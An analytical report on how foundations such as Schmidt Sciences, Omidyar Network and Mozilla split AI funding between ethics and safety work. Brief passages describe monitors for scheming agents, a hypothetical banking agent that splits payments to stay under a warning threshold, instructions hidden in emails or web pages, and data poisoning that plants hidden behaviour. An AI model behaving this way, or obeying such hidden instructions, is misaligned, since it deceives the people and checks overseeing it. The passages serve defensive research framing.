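Schmidt Sciences excludes "fairness, accountability, and bias research not tied to the questions in the agenda". It also excludes policy and governance, and work on authenticating or watermarking content. The last exclusion covers systems for marking synthetic media, one of the few proposals in the 2023 pause letter that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors supported.

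The wording leaves room for some fairness research. Leclerc gives the example of a study that looks inside a lending model for a pattern that tracks an applicant's race. A proposal only to find the pattern would probably fail, because it is about bias and because Schmidt sends interpretability-only projects to a separate pilot programme. But the researcher could propose to suppress the pattern and then test whether the model treats applicants equally on unfamiliar kinds of loan, or whether the bias comes back by another route. That would address one of the agenda's questions, about when it is better to alter a model's internal features than to retrain its behaviour.

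The applicant would still have to explain how the work might "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems", which is one of the selection criteria. Fairness would become a test case for a theory of how models generalise. A study likely to help borrowers but teach researchers little about models in general would be hard to fund. This is a milder version of the disguise that Leclerc predicted, because the researcher could describe the study honestly but would have to change what counts as success.

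Some questions in the agenda are closer to the ethics side's usual concerns. One is when long conversations lead models to manipulate or flatter users, and another is whether test results predict behaviour in places like hospitals and schools. The section on measurement cites Deborah Raji, who worked with Buolamwini on auditing facial-recognition tools. Research on social harm can therefore qualify if the harm comes from a model's behaviour and the method is technical, but a study of how employers use AI to monitor staff would not.

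Schmidt also excludes a good deal of safety work, including filters that block dangerous requests and searches for ways around a model's safeguards that don't contribute to the underlying science. It wants basic technical research, and most of the work it excludes is of other kinds, so it would be unfair to read the exclusions as hostility to AI ethics. But interpretability researchers can apply to another Schmidt programme, while the list of exclusions includes no alternative for fairness researchers.

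Schmidt promised decisions on the call for summer 2026. In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* already listed more than 50 people connected with the safety programme, a more mixed group than the terms of the call would suggest. They include prominent safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Owain Evans and David Krueger. They also include Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a well-known 2017 paper showing that language software picks up human racial and gender biases; Maarten Sap, who has studied racial bias in tools that detect hate speech; and Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote with Gebru and others the proposal for standard documents to accompany datasets.

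The list gives each person's programme but no project or amount, so it can't show whether Schmidt paid any of them for ethics research. They may have moved to safety questions for the grant. Even so, the programme evidently considers researchers with an AI ethics background qualified to do safety work. This is some evidence against Leclerc's claim that reviewers mostly recognise researchers like themselves, at least where the ethics researcher has strong technical skills.

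### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of general-purpose foundations (McGovern and Packard) funding AI safety alongside Schmidt, Tallinn and four AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's total but not each backer's share.

The AI Safety Fund awarded its first round of grants in 2024 to researchers it had invited. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they were to develop ways of evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models, for instance by attacking a model to expose its weaknesses. The fund would pay only for research on frontier models already in use. That condition excludes much of AI ethics, because the software that rejects a welfare claim or misidentifies a face is rarely a frontier model. A study of bias in a popular chatbot would meet the condition, but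 would have to compete under priorities that concern "safety-critical risks".

In December 2025 the fund announced a second group of 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received a total of more than $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's list of projects is the best record of what McGovern and Packard helped to fund. Judging by the titles and recipients, about four projects concern biology, including an AI-driven system for detecting biological threats, three concern cybersecurity, and four concern the behaviour and oversight of AI systems. The last group includes Apollo Research's monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users and a University of Toronto study of how groups of AI agents use sanctions to regulate one another.

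None of the 11 titles mentions bias, workers or civil rights. The calls for proposals had included synthetic content, a concern for both the ethics and safety camps, but none of the titles is clearly about it. One grant went to Morgan State University, a historically Black institution, to compare how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. This grant counts as safety under the rule used for the AI2050 fellows, regardless of who receives it.

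Ethics-minded donors might also care about a change in the fund's management. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four AI companies that back the fund, then took over directly. The Forum therefore came to manage money that two charitable foundations had given for the study of frontier models, which those companies make. It has said that it will spend what remains on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles in safety and security, so the fund is unlikely to broaden towards AI ethics.

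Strictly read, the second level of cross-funding, the shared grantee, would include all of the fund's recipients, because each gets money from both Tallinn and Packard. But this is a weak form of shared funding, because the money went into one account under terms set by the safety side. Tallinn's and Packard's staff did not separately approve Apollo Research for their own reasons. The fund does show that McGovern and Packard were willing to pay for AI safety, which Packard has also done directly.

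### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads. The other early backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the public funder UK Research and Innovation. The project started with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it has grown to £27 million with new partners, including Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million.

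The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. It then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and 60 received grants.

The funded projects come from many disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system might keep it under control, and what happens when designers decide what the system remembers and forgets. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Ganguli, the AI2050 fellow, is working with the physicist Eva Silverstein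 on a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The sole purpose of all of this is to make AI follow human intentions and stay under human control. An economist who joins an alignment project brings a new method to AI safety, but isn't an AI ethics researcher. None of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI appears among the Alignment Project's backers either, so Schmidt's contribution is the closest the project has to money from a general-purpose foundation. That contribution funded safety research, as the foundations' money in the AI Safety Fund did. UK AISI doesn't say how much of the Alignment Project's funding came from Schmidt.

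### How far Schmidt's funding crosses between the camps

Schmidt meets the first level of cross-funding, where one funder pays for work in both fields. Perdomo's and Wilder's fellowships are ethics grants, and Gleave's and Grosse's are safety grants. But safety has its own programme, two joint funds and a share of the AI2050 fellows, while ethics has only a share of the fellows.

Schmidt Sciences doesn't fit the second level well, because it is neither a funder rooted in AI safety nor one of the public-interest foundations. Sharing grantees with either group would be little evidence of whether the two groups agree. Schmidt's part in the AI Safety Fund counts only in the weak sense already described.

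AI2050 has the most potential at the third level, integration. Fellows meet every year and can apply for extra money to work together. They had carried out 17 collaborations by November 2025, and Schmidt Sciences described two of them: a workshop on AI for drug discovery and chemistry, and an international seminar for philosophers who study normative questions about AI. The workshop involved neither camp, and though the seminar might have included people from both, its description mentions only philosophers. Choi's project and Kasirzadeh's research on the divide are better evidence that Schmidt sometimes pays for work that draws on both fields. Each researcher was already interested in both fields, and the terms of the fellowship didn't require them to combine the two.

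Schmidt's defenders could reply that a scientific programme need not think about camps. AI2050 organises its fellows by "hard problems" and puts Perdomo's work under "responsibility" and Wilder's under "access". On this view, sorting the fellows into ethics and safety, as in the table, imposes a political quarrel on people doing research. The two fields also share technical problems, which supports this view. One of Wilder's papers is about how to evaluate a model when real conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem that recurs throughout the safety programme's agenda. If separate categories keep the camps apart, as Leclerc argues, a funder that ignores the categories may be doing what is needed.

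The reply works fairly well for AI2050. It fails for the safety programme, because Schmidt Sciences itself named fairness, accountability and bias as subjects that need a special connection to the agenda, while researchers who propose to study deception in AI models don't have to show that their work will make the models fairer. Leaving out the labels also doesn't by itself get people to work together, since a chemist, a labour economist and a safety researcher can attend the same annual meeting without changing their projects.

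Schmidt Sciences could easily make AI2050 more demanding by reserving some of its collaboration money for projects that safety and ethics researchers design together, with both signing the results. The program already has suitable pairs of fellows. Francis Bach, a senior fellow in the 2026 cohort, is building an external audit to judge when an AI system has enough evidence to act and when it should defer, according to ELLIS. Perdomo, in the same cohort, wants public agencies to be able to trust AI systems that decide who gets help. A joint project could audit one such agency's system.

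## Omidyar Network and Mozilla

Omidyar Network and Mozilla came to AI through work on digital rights and responsible technology. Their reputation for supporting both AI ethics and AI safety depends largely on how they have used the word "safety" since 2023. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment firm of Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. Mozilla is the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and its foundation makes grants. Both belong to Humanity AI, but the grants each makes on its own are a better guide to its priorities.

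### Omidyar's $30 million

On 5 December, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million commitment to the responsible development of generative AI. It expected the money to "bridge gaps between industry, civil society, and policymakers", which are different from the gap between AI ethics and AI safety, since nonprofits from both camps belong to civil society. Mike Kubzansky, then its chief executive, wanted to connect "private interests and the common good".

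The announcement came shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him days later. Omidyar saw this as a sign of "several growing rifts" over what AI developers should prioritise and who should govern them. It responded by trying to involve more people, so that a few dominant companies wouldn't settle these questions. It divided the work into three areas: including more perspectives, promoting competition, and making sure workers benefit.

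| Recipient | What Omidyar wanted to support | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Humane Intelligence | Audits and evaluations of AI systems | Perspectives |
| Collective Intelligence Project | "Alignment Assemblies" that bring more people into decisions about AI | Perspectives |
| AI Now Institute | Policy research on oversight and concentrated power | Competition |
| Economic Security Project Action | Proposals for governing AI, including publicly available alternatives to commercial models | Competition |
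| Private venture capital funds | Companies using generative AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis and chip design | Competition |
| AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Workers' accounts of AI for lawmakers, and corporate practices that give workers a say | Workers |

Omidyar didn't say how much each recipient would get. The venture capital investments belong to neither field, and most of the other work is AI ethics. Humane Intelligence comes closer to AI safety because it runs red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Researchers in both fields use red teaming, which can expose both racial stereotypes and instructions for making a weapon.

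The Alignment Assemblies take the word "alignment" from AI safety, where researchers mostly study how to make a model follow the intentions of the people in charge of it. The assemblies instead ask what the public would want those intentions to be. The answers could be useful to a safety laboratory, but they wouldn't help it test whether a model is deceptive.

The announcement doesn't mention existential risk, but Axios' *Scoop* reported that Omidyar meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Omidyar had commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications consultancy, to help choose its projects. The participants wanted "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" to come before existential risk.

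A funder can learn from focus groups what worries people, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Participants are also more likely to have seen a deepfake than to have thought about humans losing control of advanced AI. The method still made sense for Omidyar, which wanted the public to have more say over the technology. A safety funder would have less reason to accept the results, because part of its case for giving is that most people underestimate the danger.

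### Omidyar's giving since 2023

Omidyar has since focused more on technology but has not moved noticeably towards AI safety. The 19th (2025) reported that Omidyar had updated its mission and would fund work on the culture, governance and business of technology. Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, became its president that year and its chief executive in 2026. According to the Associated Press, Omidyar is one of the best-financed organisations trying to reduce Silicon Valley's control over AI.

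Omidyar Network's recent giving fits that description. Kindora, a service that compiles tax filings, lists a 2025 grant of $1.1 million to Korean Immigrant Workers Advocates of Southern California and describes a portfolio that includes worker power, journalism and AI governance. Omidyar also chose nine freelance journalists to spend six months reporting on the rules, institutions and people that shape technology (Omidyar Network, 2026). The journalists keep editorial control, so some might well investigate catastrophic risks, but Omidyar isn't paying them to reduce those risks.

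Omidyar called the $30 million an initial sum in 2023, but Fine Day Radio still gave that figure as the size of the generative AI portfolio in a report on Jawando's appointment. Omidyar may have added little, or it may have counted later AI grants elsewhere.

There is no sign of an Omidyar grant aimed at catastrophic risk, though Omidyar doesn't announce everything it gives, so a small grant could have escaped notice. The Frontier Model Forum also doesn't name Omidyar among the philanthropic backers of the AI Safety Fund, although it does name the Packard and McGovern foundations.

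Jawando does use the language of safety, telling a reporter in 2026 that the "responsible and safe use of AI" shouldn't be "just one company's mantra" and that a public framework for governing it was missing. Many safety researchers would agree, and an organisation that lobbies for binding rules could end up helping both camps. But supporting a policy that both camps like doesn't count as funding both. On the available evidence, Omidyar funded work on AI ethics and on competition in the AI industry, and doesn't reach even the first level of cross-funding.

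### Mozilla's case for openness

Mozilla has argued about AI safety much more directly. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it worked with Columbia University on the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter with 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people could misuse openly available models or deploy them badly, but argued that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight corporate control was the only protection against society-wide harm.

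The statement gives three reasons for openness: independent researchers could study the risks, regulators could monitor large systems with better tools, and new companies could enter the market. AI safety researchers could share the first two aims, but the leading signatories don't seem to represent both the ethics and safety camps. They include well-known critics of AI's present harms, such as Buolamwini, Raji and AI Now's Amba Kak, alongside executives from Meta and Mistral, which release open models and had a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions on them. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes the length and variety of the list weaker evidence than they might seem.

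A week later, Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, and a co-author proposed what they called a third path between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear" about AI. *A Third Way on AI* (Mozilla, 2023) recommended regulation, open markets and open source. They credited foundations, activists, researchers and the officials behind the American government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with developing this position. Most of them worked on the harms of AI already in use. Surman's third way therefore lies between enthusiasm for AI and fear of it, not halfway between AI ethics and AI safety.

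The essay leaves room for longer-term risks. Surman and his co-author praised President Biden's executive order on AI for addressing present risks while exploring more speculative ones. They were less happy with the ideas that dominated the Bletchley summit, and objected to licensing large language models because licences might concentrate power in fewer companies. They also warned that some people were using fear of existential risk to propose rules that would "shut down" open-source AI.

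Mozilla's advice to other funders, published that same month, is a better guide to its grantmaking. In *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles*, Alotta, Byrd and colleagues (2023) reported that Mozilla spent about $20 million a year on philanthropy and advocacy for trustworthy AI, which it had made its main focus in 2019. They listed ten principles, each with an example, including that funders should assume AI affects whatever social justice issue they already support and should treat the people affected by AI as experts on it.

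The ten examples belong almost entirely to AI ethics and the broader field of public-interest AI, and none concerns catastrophic risk. One grantee collected the reports that screening companies sell to landlords, to find out whether the companies' algorithms keep marginalised people from getting housing. Another, AI Forensics, built a tool to track what TikTok suppresses and used it to show that TikTok had blocked international content for users in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Even the principle about investing "in the long-term" covers things like computing education and new ways to manage data, with a horizon of five or ten years.

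Under the eighth principle, funders should encourage, or even require, grantees to release their tools under open-source licences. Mozilla makes exceptions. It supported Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that built a collection of recorded speech and lets others use it only for projects that benefit Māori people. So Mozilla already accepts some limits on openness. It disagrees with the safety camp about whether the danger from powerful models is another good reason for them.

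### The Columbia Convening

Mozilla and Columbia followed the letter with a series of meetings. The first, in February 2024, led to a framework for describing how open a model is, since developers may release a model's weights but keep its training data secret. Several people from Mozilla and one from Omidyar co-wrote the framework paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024).

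The second meeting, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, was about safety. A working group spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and more than 45 people then met to develop what the organisers called "A Research Agenda for a Different AI Safety". François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) described five tracks in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*. The first would look for harms that governments and large technology companies leave out when they talk about safety. The others would cover open-source safety tools, filters for harmful content, AI agents, and ways for the public to influence safety systems.

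François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. The work on filters shows how closely the two camps' subjects can overlap. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what users type and what the main model answers. Early versions of one such program from Google rated comments as more toxic if they contained words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words had often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. Making such a filter stricter catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless remarks about the same groups, so developers need to consider both safety and fairness to set it properly.

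The work on agents comes closest to the usual concerns of AI safety. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can view balances, save payment templates and schedule payments. Each ability seems harmless alone, but the agent could combine them to send three payments of $9,999 at 3 a.m., when a single payment of $30,000 would have triggered a warning. Checking each action separately would miss the problem, so they recommend judging the whole sequence, perhaps with a second AI system monitoring the first.

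Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents, which the AI Safety Fund supported, have a related purpose. But François and colleagues worried less about scheming than about unclear requests from users and outsiders who hide malicious instructions in an email or web page. A monitor for one kind of failure might help with the other, so monitoring is a plausible subject for a joint project.

The 51 participants named in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* could have been the start of such a project. The ethics side had Raji, Abeba Birhane, and Heidy Khlaaf from AI Now. The safety side had David Krueger, whom Schmidt also supports. It arguably also had Dawn Song, the AI2050 fellow who works on provably secure code, and Sarah Schwettmann, whose organisation Transluce builds tools for examining AI models. Most of the others came from technology companies, universities and open-source groups,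 and did not clearly belong to either side.

The two camps had different roles. Raji and Khlaaf were in the working group that framed the discussion, along with Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which Omidyar funds. Krueger, Song and Schwettmann were not in that group, and none of them appears in the byline of the proceedings, although François and colleagues recognise the wider group of participants as co-authors. The event brought members of both camps into one room, which is more than most of the funding discussed so far did. But it is weak evidence of integration, because people from AI ethics and the open-source movement had already decided what the meeting was about.

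### A wider meaning of "safety"

François and colleagues wanted a different definition because "safety" in AI has often meant preventing accidents or aligning a system with particular goals. In fields like healthcare and energy, it means that a system doesn't harm people or their environment. By that definition, a reliable model can still be unsafe if a hospital uses it to transcribe consultations and it invents a treatment. How much error is acceptable also depends on the use, since a mistake that a school could tolerate might kill a patient.

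François and colleagues compare this with car safety. Government standards can protect only the people inside the car, or they can also protect pedestrians. A larger car may please its buyer but endanger everyone else, so someone has to decide whose safety counts. They think AI developers have concentrated on users and neglected the people AI systems make decisions about. They want attention to policing, welfare algorithms, military targeting and environmental damage.

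This definition connects the three parts of Mozilla's position. If safety depends on how people use a system, present harms are safety problems. The people who suffer them will know things that developers don't, which is a reason for public participation. Outsiders can also investigate a system more easily if it is open. Omidyar followed a similar strategy with less theory and less emphasis on open source. It wanted to broaden participation in AI "safety", and the AFL-CIO institute it funded described its work as developing "safe and accountable AI" for workers.

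The broader definition helps the two camps notice that they sometimes need the same thing, such as detailed records of a model's training data. François and colleagues want these records partly because of the ethics side's concerns about labour and privacy. They also want them because an attacker could plant harmful examples in the data to give the model a hidden behaviour, a familiar worry in AI safety.

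But broadening the term "AI safety" can also obscure which problems are being addressed. A government that promises money for "AI safety" could spend it all on content filters and none on research into loss of control. François and colleagues include nearly every kind of harm in their definition, but their practical work concentrated on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little technical skill. They left out attacks by skilled adversaries and most methods for aligning a model because these needed a separate discussion.

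They had a sensible reason, since they were writing for developers who build products from existing open models and can't change how those models were trained. They also argued that the debate about openness had focused on malicious people and neglected the harm that careless or well-meaning developers do. Still, the choice meant that the agenda for a different AI safety set aside much of what the existing field covers, including the misuse that leads many safety researchers to oppose releasing the most powerful models.

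### Whether open weights are too dangerous

That opposition begins with a practical difference between keeping a model's weights private and publishing them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. When a company keeps them private and sells access, it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The company can't recall or fix those copies, even if researchers discover a year later that the model helps people make biological weapons.

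Mozilla replied in its 2023 statement that proprietary models can be abused too. François and colleagues add that in cybersecurity, defenders benefit from sharing tools that attackers would probably get anyway. Surman and his co-author would rather developers explore responsible ways to release open models than have governments shut those models down over speculative fears. Mozilla also argues that secrecy would let a few companies control an important technology, and outsiders would have to trust what those companies said about it.

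The first part doesn't resolve the objection, because although criminals can abuse a closed model, its owner can respond in ways that the publisher of an open model can't. The comparison with cybersecurity is better, but it depends on defenders being able to use what they learn. A company can often fix its software soon after someone publishes a flaw, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, so the comparison may fail in the cases that safety researchers fear most. Tools that make an open model's safeguards hard to remove could help. François and colleagues list one such method, but they describe most training methods for resisting attacks on safeguards as research products that aren't ready for ordinary developers.

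Mozilla's argument that openness helps research is stronger. To study a model's internal workings, researchers need access to them. François and colleagues say that Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google released for finding recognisable concepts inside its open Gemma models, could benefit AI safety for years. The study of racial bias in lending that Leclerc imagined would need similar access. The two camps could therefore work together on an open model, even if they disagreed about whether the next, more powerful one should be open.

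The dispute also matters less for most of Mozilla's grants than its public statements suggest. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Mozilla had asked for small AI models that run on a person's own device and had chosen 14 open-source projects for up to $100,000 each, including a Swahili language model and a data tool for artists. Someone who opposes releasing the weights of the most capable models could support all of these projects. The conflict is over frontier models, and it has become harder to avoid because open models perform nearly as well as the leading closed ones, as François and colleagues report. That makes openness more useful both to researchers and to anyone planning serious harm.

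### What Mozilla paid for afterwards

The largest project to come out of this work is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that provides free, open-source safety software and launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to Mozilla's *ROOST*, Mozilla gave a "small seed grant" to the Columbia research that became ROOST, and the convening helped shape some of its priorities. François confirms in *Launching ROOST* that Mozilla was involved from the beginning.

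Mozilla's share of the credit for ROOST is limited, however. ROOST started with $28 million, and François lists Mozilla among its launch partners rather than the founding partners "without whom this organization could not have hatched". The founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, along with the McGovern and Knight foundations and Eric Schmidt's organisations. McGovern and Schmidt had also backed the AI Safety Fund, so a few funders were supporting two quite different kinds of work that were both called safety.

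ROOST's main early purpose was to protect children online. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) describes tools to identify, review and report child sexual abuse material. Many existing tools compare images with a database of known material, so they miss new images, including ones that AI generates. Small companies also struggle to access the databases. This work is valuable, but it belongs to "trust and safety", the field that protects users of online platforms, and falls outside AI safety and most AI ethics research. ROOST has since partnered with Mila, the Canadian research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, but their joint work is also starting with the safety of young people.

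Mozilla's own later grants are closer to AI ethics. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) introduced an incubator to help new projects become sustainable. Its first group works on data access and transparency, in climate and AI accountability. The foundation then offered a total of $1 million to ten projects on AI and democracy. *As AI reshapes democracy, Mozilla Foundation bets $1M on builders of alternatives* lists priorities including algorithmic accountability, reliable information and community-led governance. Mozilla planned to announce the chosen projects on 1 June 2026. The foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* sought up to ten new fellows, whom it described as people building "better technology futures".

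An effective altruism website with roots in AI safety advertised the democracy grants in *Incubator, Democracy x AI Cohort*, under the heading "AI safety & policy". This is slight evidence that applicants from the safety side might have felt welcome, because the heading could cover almost any work on governing AI. A project to help citizens scrutinise AI companies could have satisfied both Mozilla and a safety funder.

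Mozilla nevertheless did more to contest the meaning of safety than to fund both camps. It funded a meeting that some safety researchers attended and gave seed money for safety tools, but it doesn't appear to have funded research on loss of control or other catastrophic risks. In its blog post about ROOST, Mozilla referred to the "so-called existential risks" that dominated the Bletchley summit and welcomed the turn towards openness over the next 15 months as important progress. This wording suggests that Mozilla wasn't trying to reconcile the two camps.

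Mozilla's grant terms might also discourage some safety researchers. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice about the democracy grants, applicants had to have some open-source code or a definite plan to release some. Humanity AI later adopted a milder version for its 2026 open call, giving priority to open models in proposals that rely on AI models. These rules are easier for a group that tracks what TikTok hides than for a laboratory that tests whether AI can help make a pathogen, because the laboratory's best tools could also help an attacker.

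## The foundation coalitions of 2023 and 2025

Omidyar Network and Mozilla have also joined other foundations in two coalitions, each with ten members. One formed in November 2023 around the priorities of Kamala Harris, then the American vice president. The other, Humanity AI, began in October 2025. A coalition can fund work that its members wouldn't choose alone, and both of these seemed open to funding AI safety, since the 2023 coalition's priorities included interpretability and Humanity AI's include security. But so far, neither appears to have paid for research on catastrophic risks.

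### The coalition announced with Harris

Harris announced the coalition on 1 November 2023, while she was in Britain for the Bletchley Park summit. Its members were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Heising-Simons foundations, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. According to the White House, they had together committed more than $200 million and would form a network to coordinate new grants.

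On the same day, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that would evaluate dangerous capabilities in AI models and prepare guidance on algorithmic discrimination. A single organisation would therefore do work that mattered to both camps. The foundations' giving had the narrower aim of promoting AI that served workers, consumers, communities and "historically marginalized people".

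The coalition adopted five priorities from Harris: protecting democracy and rights, using AI to innovate in the public interest, empowering workers, improving "transparency, interpretability, and accountability", and developing international rules. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) describes the foundations' work on the fourth priority as holding companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias, pressing them to be more transparent, and funding research on monopoly in the technology industry. This work is quite different from AI safety, although interpretability sounds the most like it.

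None of that work requires looking inside a model. The foundations may have used "interpretability" to mean that people should get an understandable explanation when a system makes a decision about them, a common demand in AI ethics. The word doesn't seem essential to the plan, since the White House left it out of its own summary of the five priorities.

The foundations acknowledged larger dangers. Michele Jawando, then a senior vice president at Omidyar, wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms", and the joint statement listed threats to national and international security. However, the projects it described dealt with issues such as election disinformation, labour rights and computer science education. The work on international rules might have helped AI safety indirectly, but there too the foundations emphasised research on discrimination and a place for civil society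 in the negotiations.

### How much of the $200 million was new

The MacArthur Foundation wrote that the members were "already investing" more than $200 million in these priorities. Omidyar wrote that they were "collectively contributing" that sum and described its examples as "ongoing work" that builds on "years of investment". The White House used the word "committed", which could describe either old or new money. So at least a large part of the total was probably going to existing work before Harris's announcement.

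It is impossible to calculate how much of the $200 million was new money, because the foundations didn't say which years the total covered, how much each of them gave or which grants they counted. They could have reached $200 million without much new money. Mozilla was already spending about $20 million a year on trustworthy AI, which over four years would come to $80 million, or two-fifths of the total. Ford and MacArthur had also been funding AI ethics for years. But Omidyar announced its $30 million for generative AI a month after the coalition formed, and it is unclear whether that money was part of the $200 million.

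If most of the money predated the coalition, the coalition can't take credit for the grants that money funded. It could still have influenced later grants through the funders' network, and its members planned to meet people from other sectors in 2024 to review progress. But the coordination would be among ten foundations that mostly funded AI ethics, and no large AI safety donor was a member.

### How Humanity AI is organised

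Humanity AI launched on 14 October 2025. Six members of the 2023 coalition joined it: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. Open Society, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and Wallace did not. The four new members were the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon is the largest American funder of the arts and humanities, and Lumina works on higher education, so the new members moved the coalition towards culture and education.

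Omidyar and MacArthur chair the coalition, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors is its fiscal sponsor, meaning it holds the pooled money and employs the staff for a project that isn't a separate charity. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that the members make their aligned grants with input from the group.

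The requirements for aligned grants are loose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that each member must make grants in at least one of the coalition's five areas. No member therefore has to fund work on security. Mellon could meet its obligation entirely through grants for culture, and Lumina through grants for education.

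### Two lists of priorities

The 2023 coalition took its priorities from Harris, while Humanity AI's members drew up their own. The two lists compare as follows.

| 2023 priority | Closest Humanity AI area | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, rights and freedoms | Democracy | Little |
| AI innovation in the public interest | Education, in part | Schools and universities get their own area, but innovation in general doesn't |
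| Empowering workers | Labor and economy | Little |
| Transparency, interpretability and accountability | None of its own | Accountability moves into democracy and security, and interpretability disappears |
| International rules and norms | None | Dropped as a priority |
| None | Humanities and culture | New, with an emphasis on protecting artists' work |
| None | Security | New |

Politics may explain some of the changes. By October 2025 the Trump administration was rolling back regulation to speed up AI development, and Jawando told The Business Journal (2025) that this was one reason foundations needed to give more and work together. An American coalition had less reason to organise its giving around international rules while its own government was abandoning domestic ones. The new members' interests probably explain the attention to artists and students.

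Dropping interpretability probably made little difference to researchers who study the inside of AI models, because the 2023 coalition hadn't described any work of that kind. But it might have removed one argument for funding them. An applicant who wanted to study how a language model encodes racial bias, as in Leclerc's example, could have pointed to the word "interpretability" in the 2023 list, while Humanity AI's five areas contain no equivalent.

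Security is the item on the new list most likely to cover AI safety, but the founders have described it differently. The MacArthur Foundation gave the examples of driverless cars and credit decisions. Omidyar wrote of "AI security risks across critical sectors like climate and energy", which could cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a danger that many safety researchers take seriously. An Associated Press article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the aim as "defending personal security".

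In its own description, published in Tech Jobs for Good's *Humanity AI*, Humanity AI blames Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" approach for widespread harm to people and communities. On this account, security is mostly a problem of careless companies. A safety researcher could argue that a company is careless in this way when it releases a model it can't control, and none of the definitions rules that out. Humanity AI's choice of grantees would show whether it accepts the argument.

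### The first pooled grants

In May 2026 Humanity AI awarded $8 million from its pooled fund, or 1.6 percent of the $500 million pledge. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and the remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The Ford Foundation counts 12 grantees, apparently because it includes the Digital Public Library of America, a partner in AI Civics.

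The table classifies each award by its stated purpose, as with the AI2050 fellows, and adds a category for public-interest AI work that isn't mainly about harm from AI systems.

| Grantee | Purpose of the grant | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government | Ethics |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Civil rights and civil liberties, through advocacy and regulation | Ethics |
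| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Accountability and repair for harms from digital technology and AI | Ethics |
| DAIR | Connecting researchers who work with communities | Ethics |
| Pulitzer Center | Helping journalists around the world report on AI | Ethics |
| TechEquity | Holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects | Ethics |
| Kinfolk Tech | Using art and technology to change how people remember | Other public-interest AI |
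| Student Defense | Guidance for colleges that adopt AI, especially poorer ones | Other public-interest AI |
| AI Civics | Giving communities a say in AI, starting with events in libraries | Other public-interest AI |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Policy analysis and public discussion of major AI issues | Could include safety |
| Partnership on AI | Joint research by academics, civil society, industry and media | Could include safety |

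By this count, $3 million went to AI ethics, $4 million to other public-interest work and $1 million to organisations that might spend some of it on AI safety. No grant was specifically for safety. Some of the classifications are arguable. Student Defense's project has "ethics" in its name, and a journalist at the Pulitzer Center could investigate a laboratory that had lost control of a model. But reclassifying these grants would mostly change the totals for ethics and other public-interest work.

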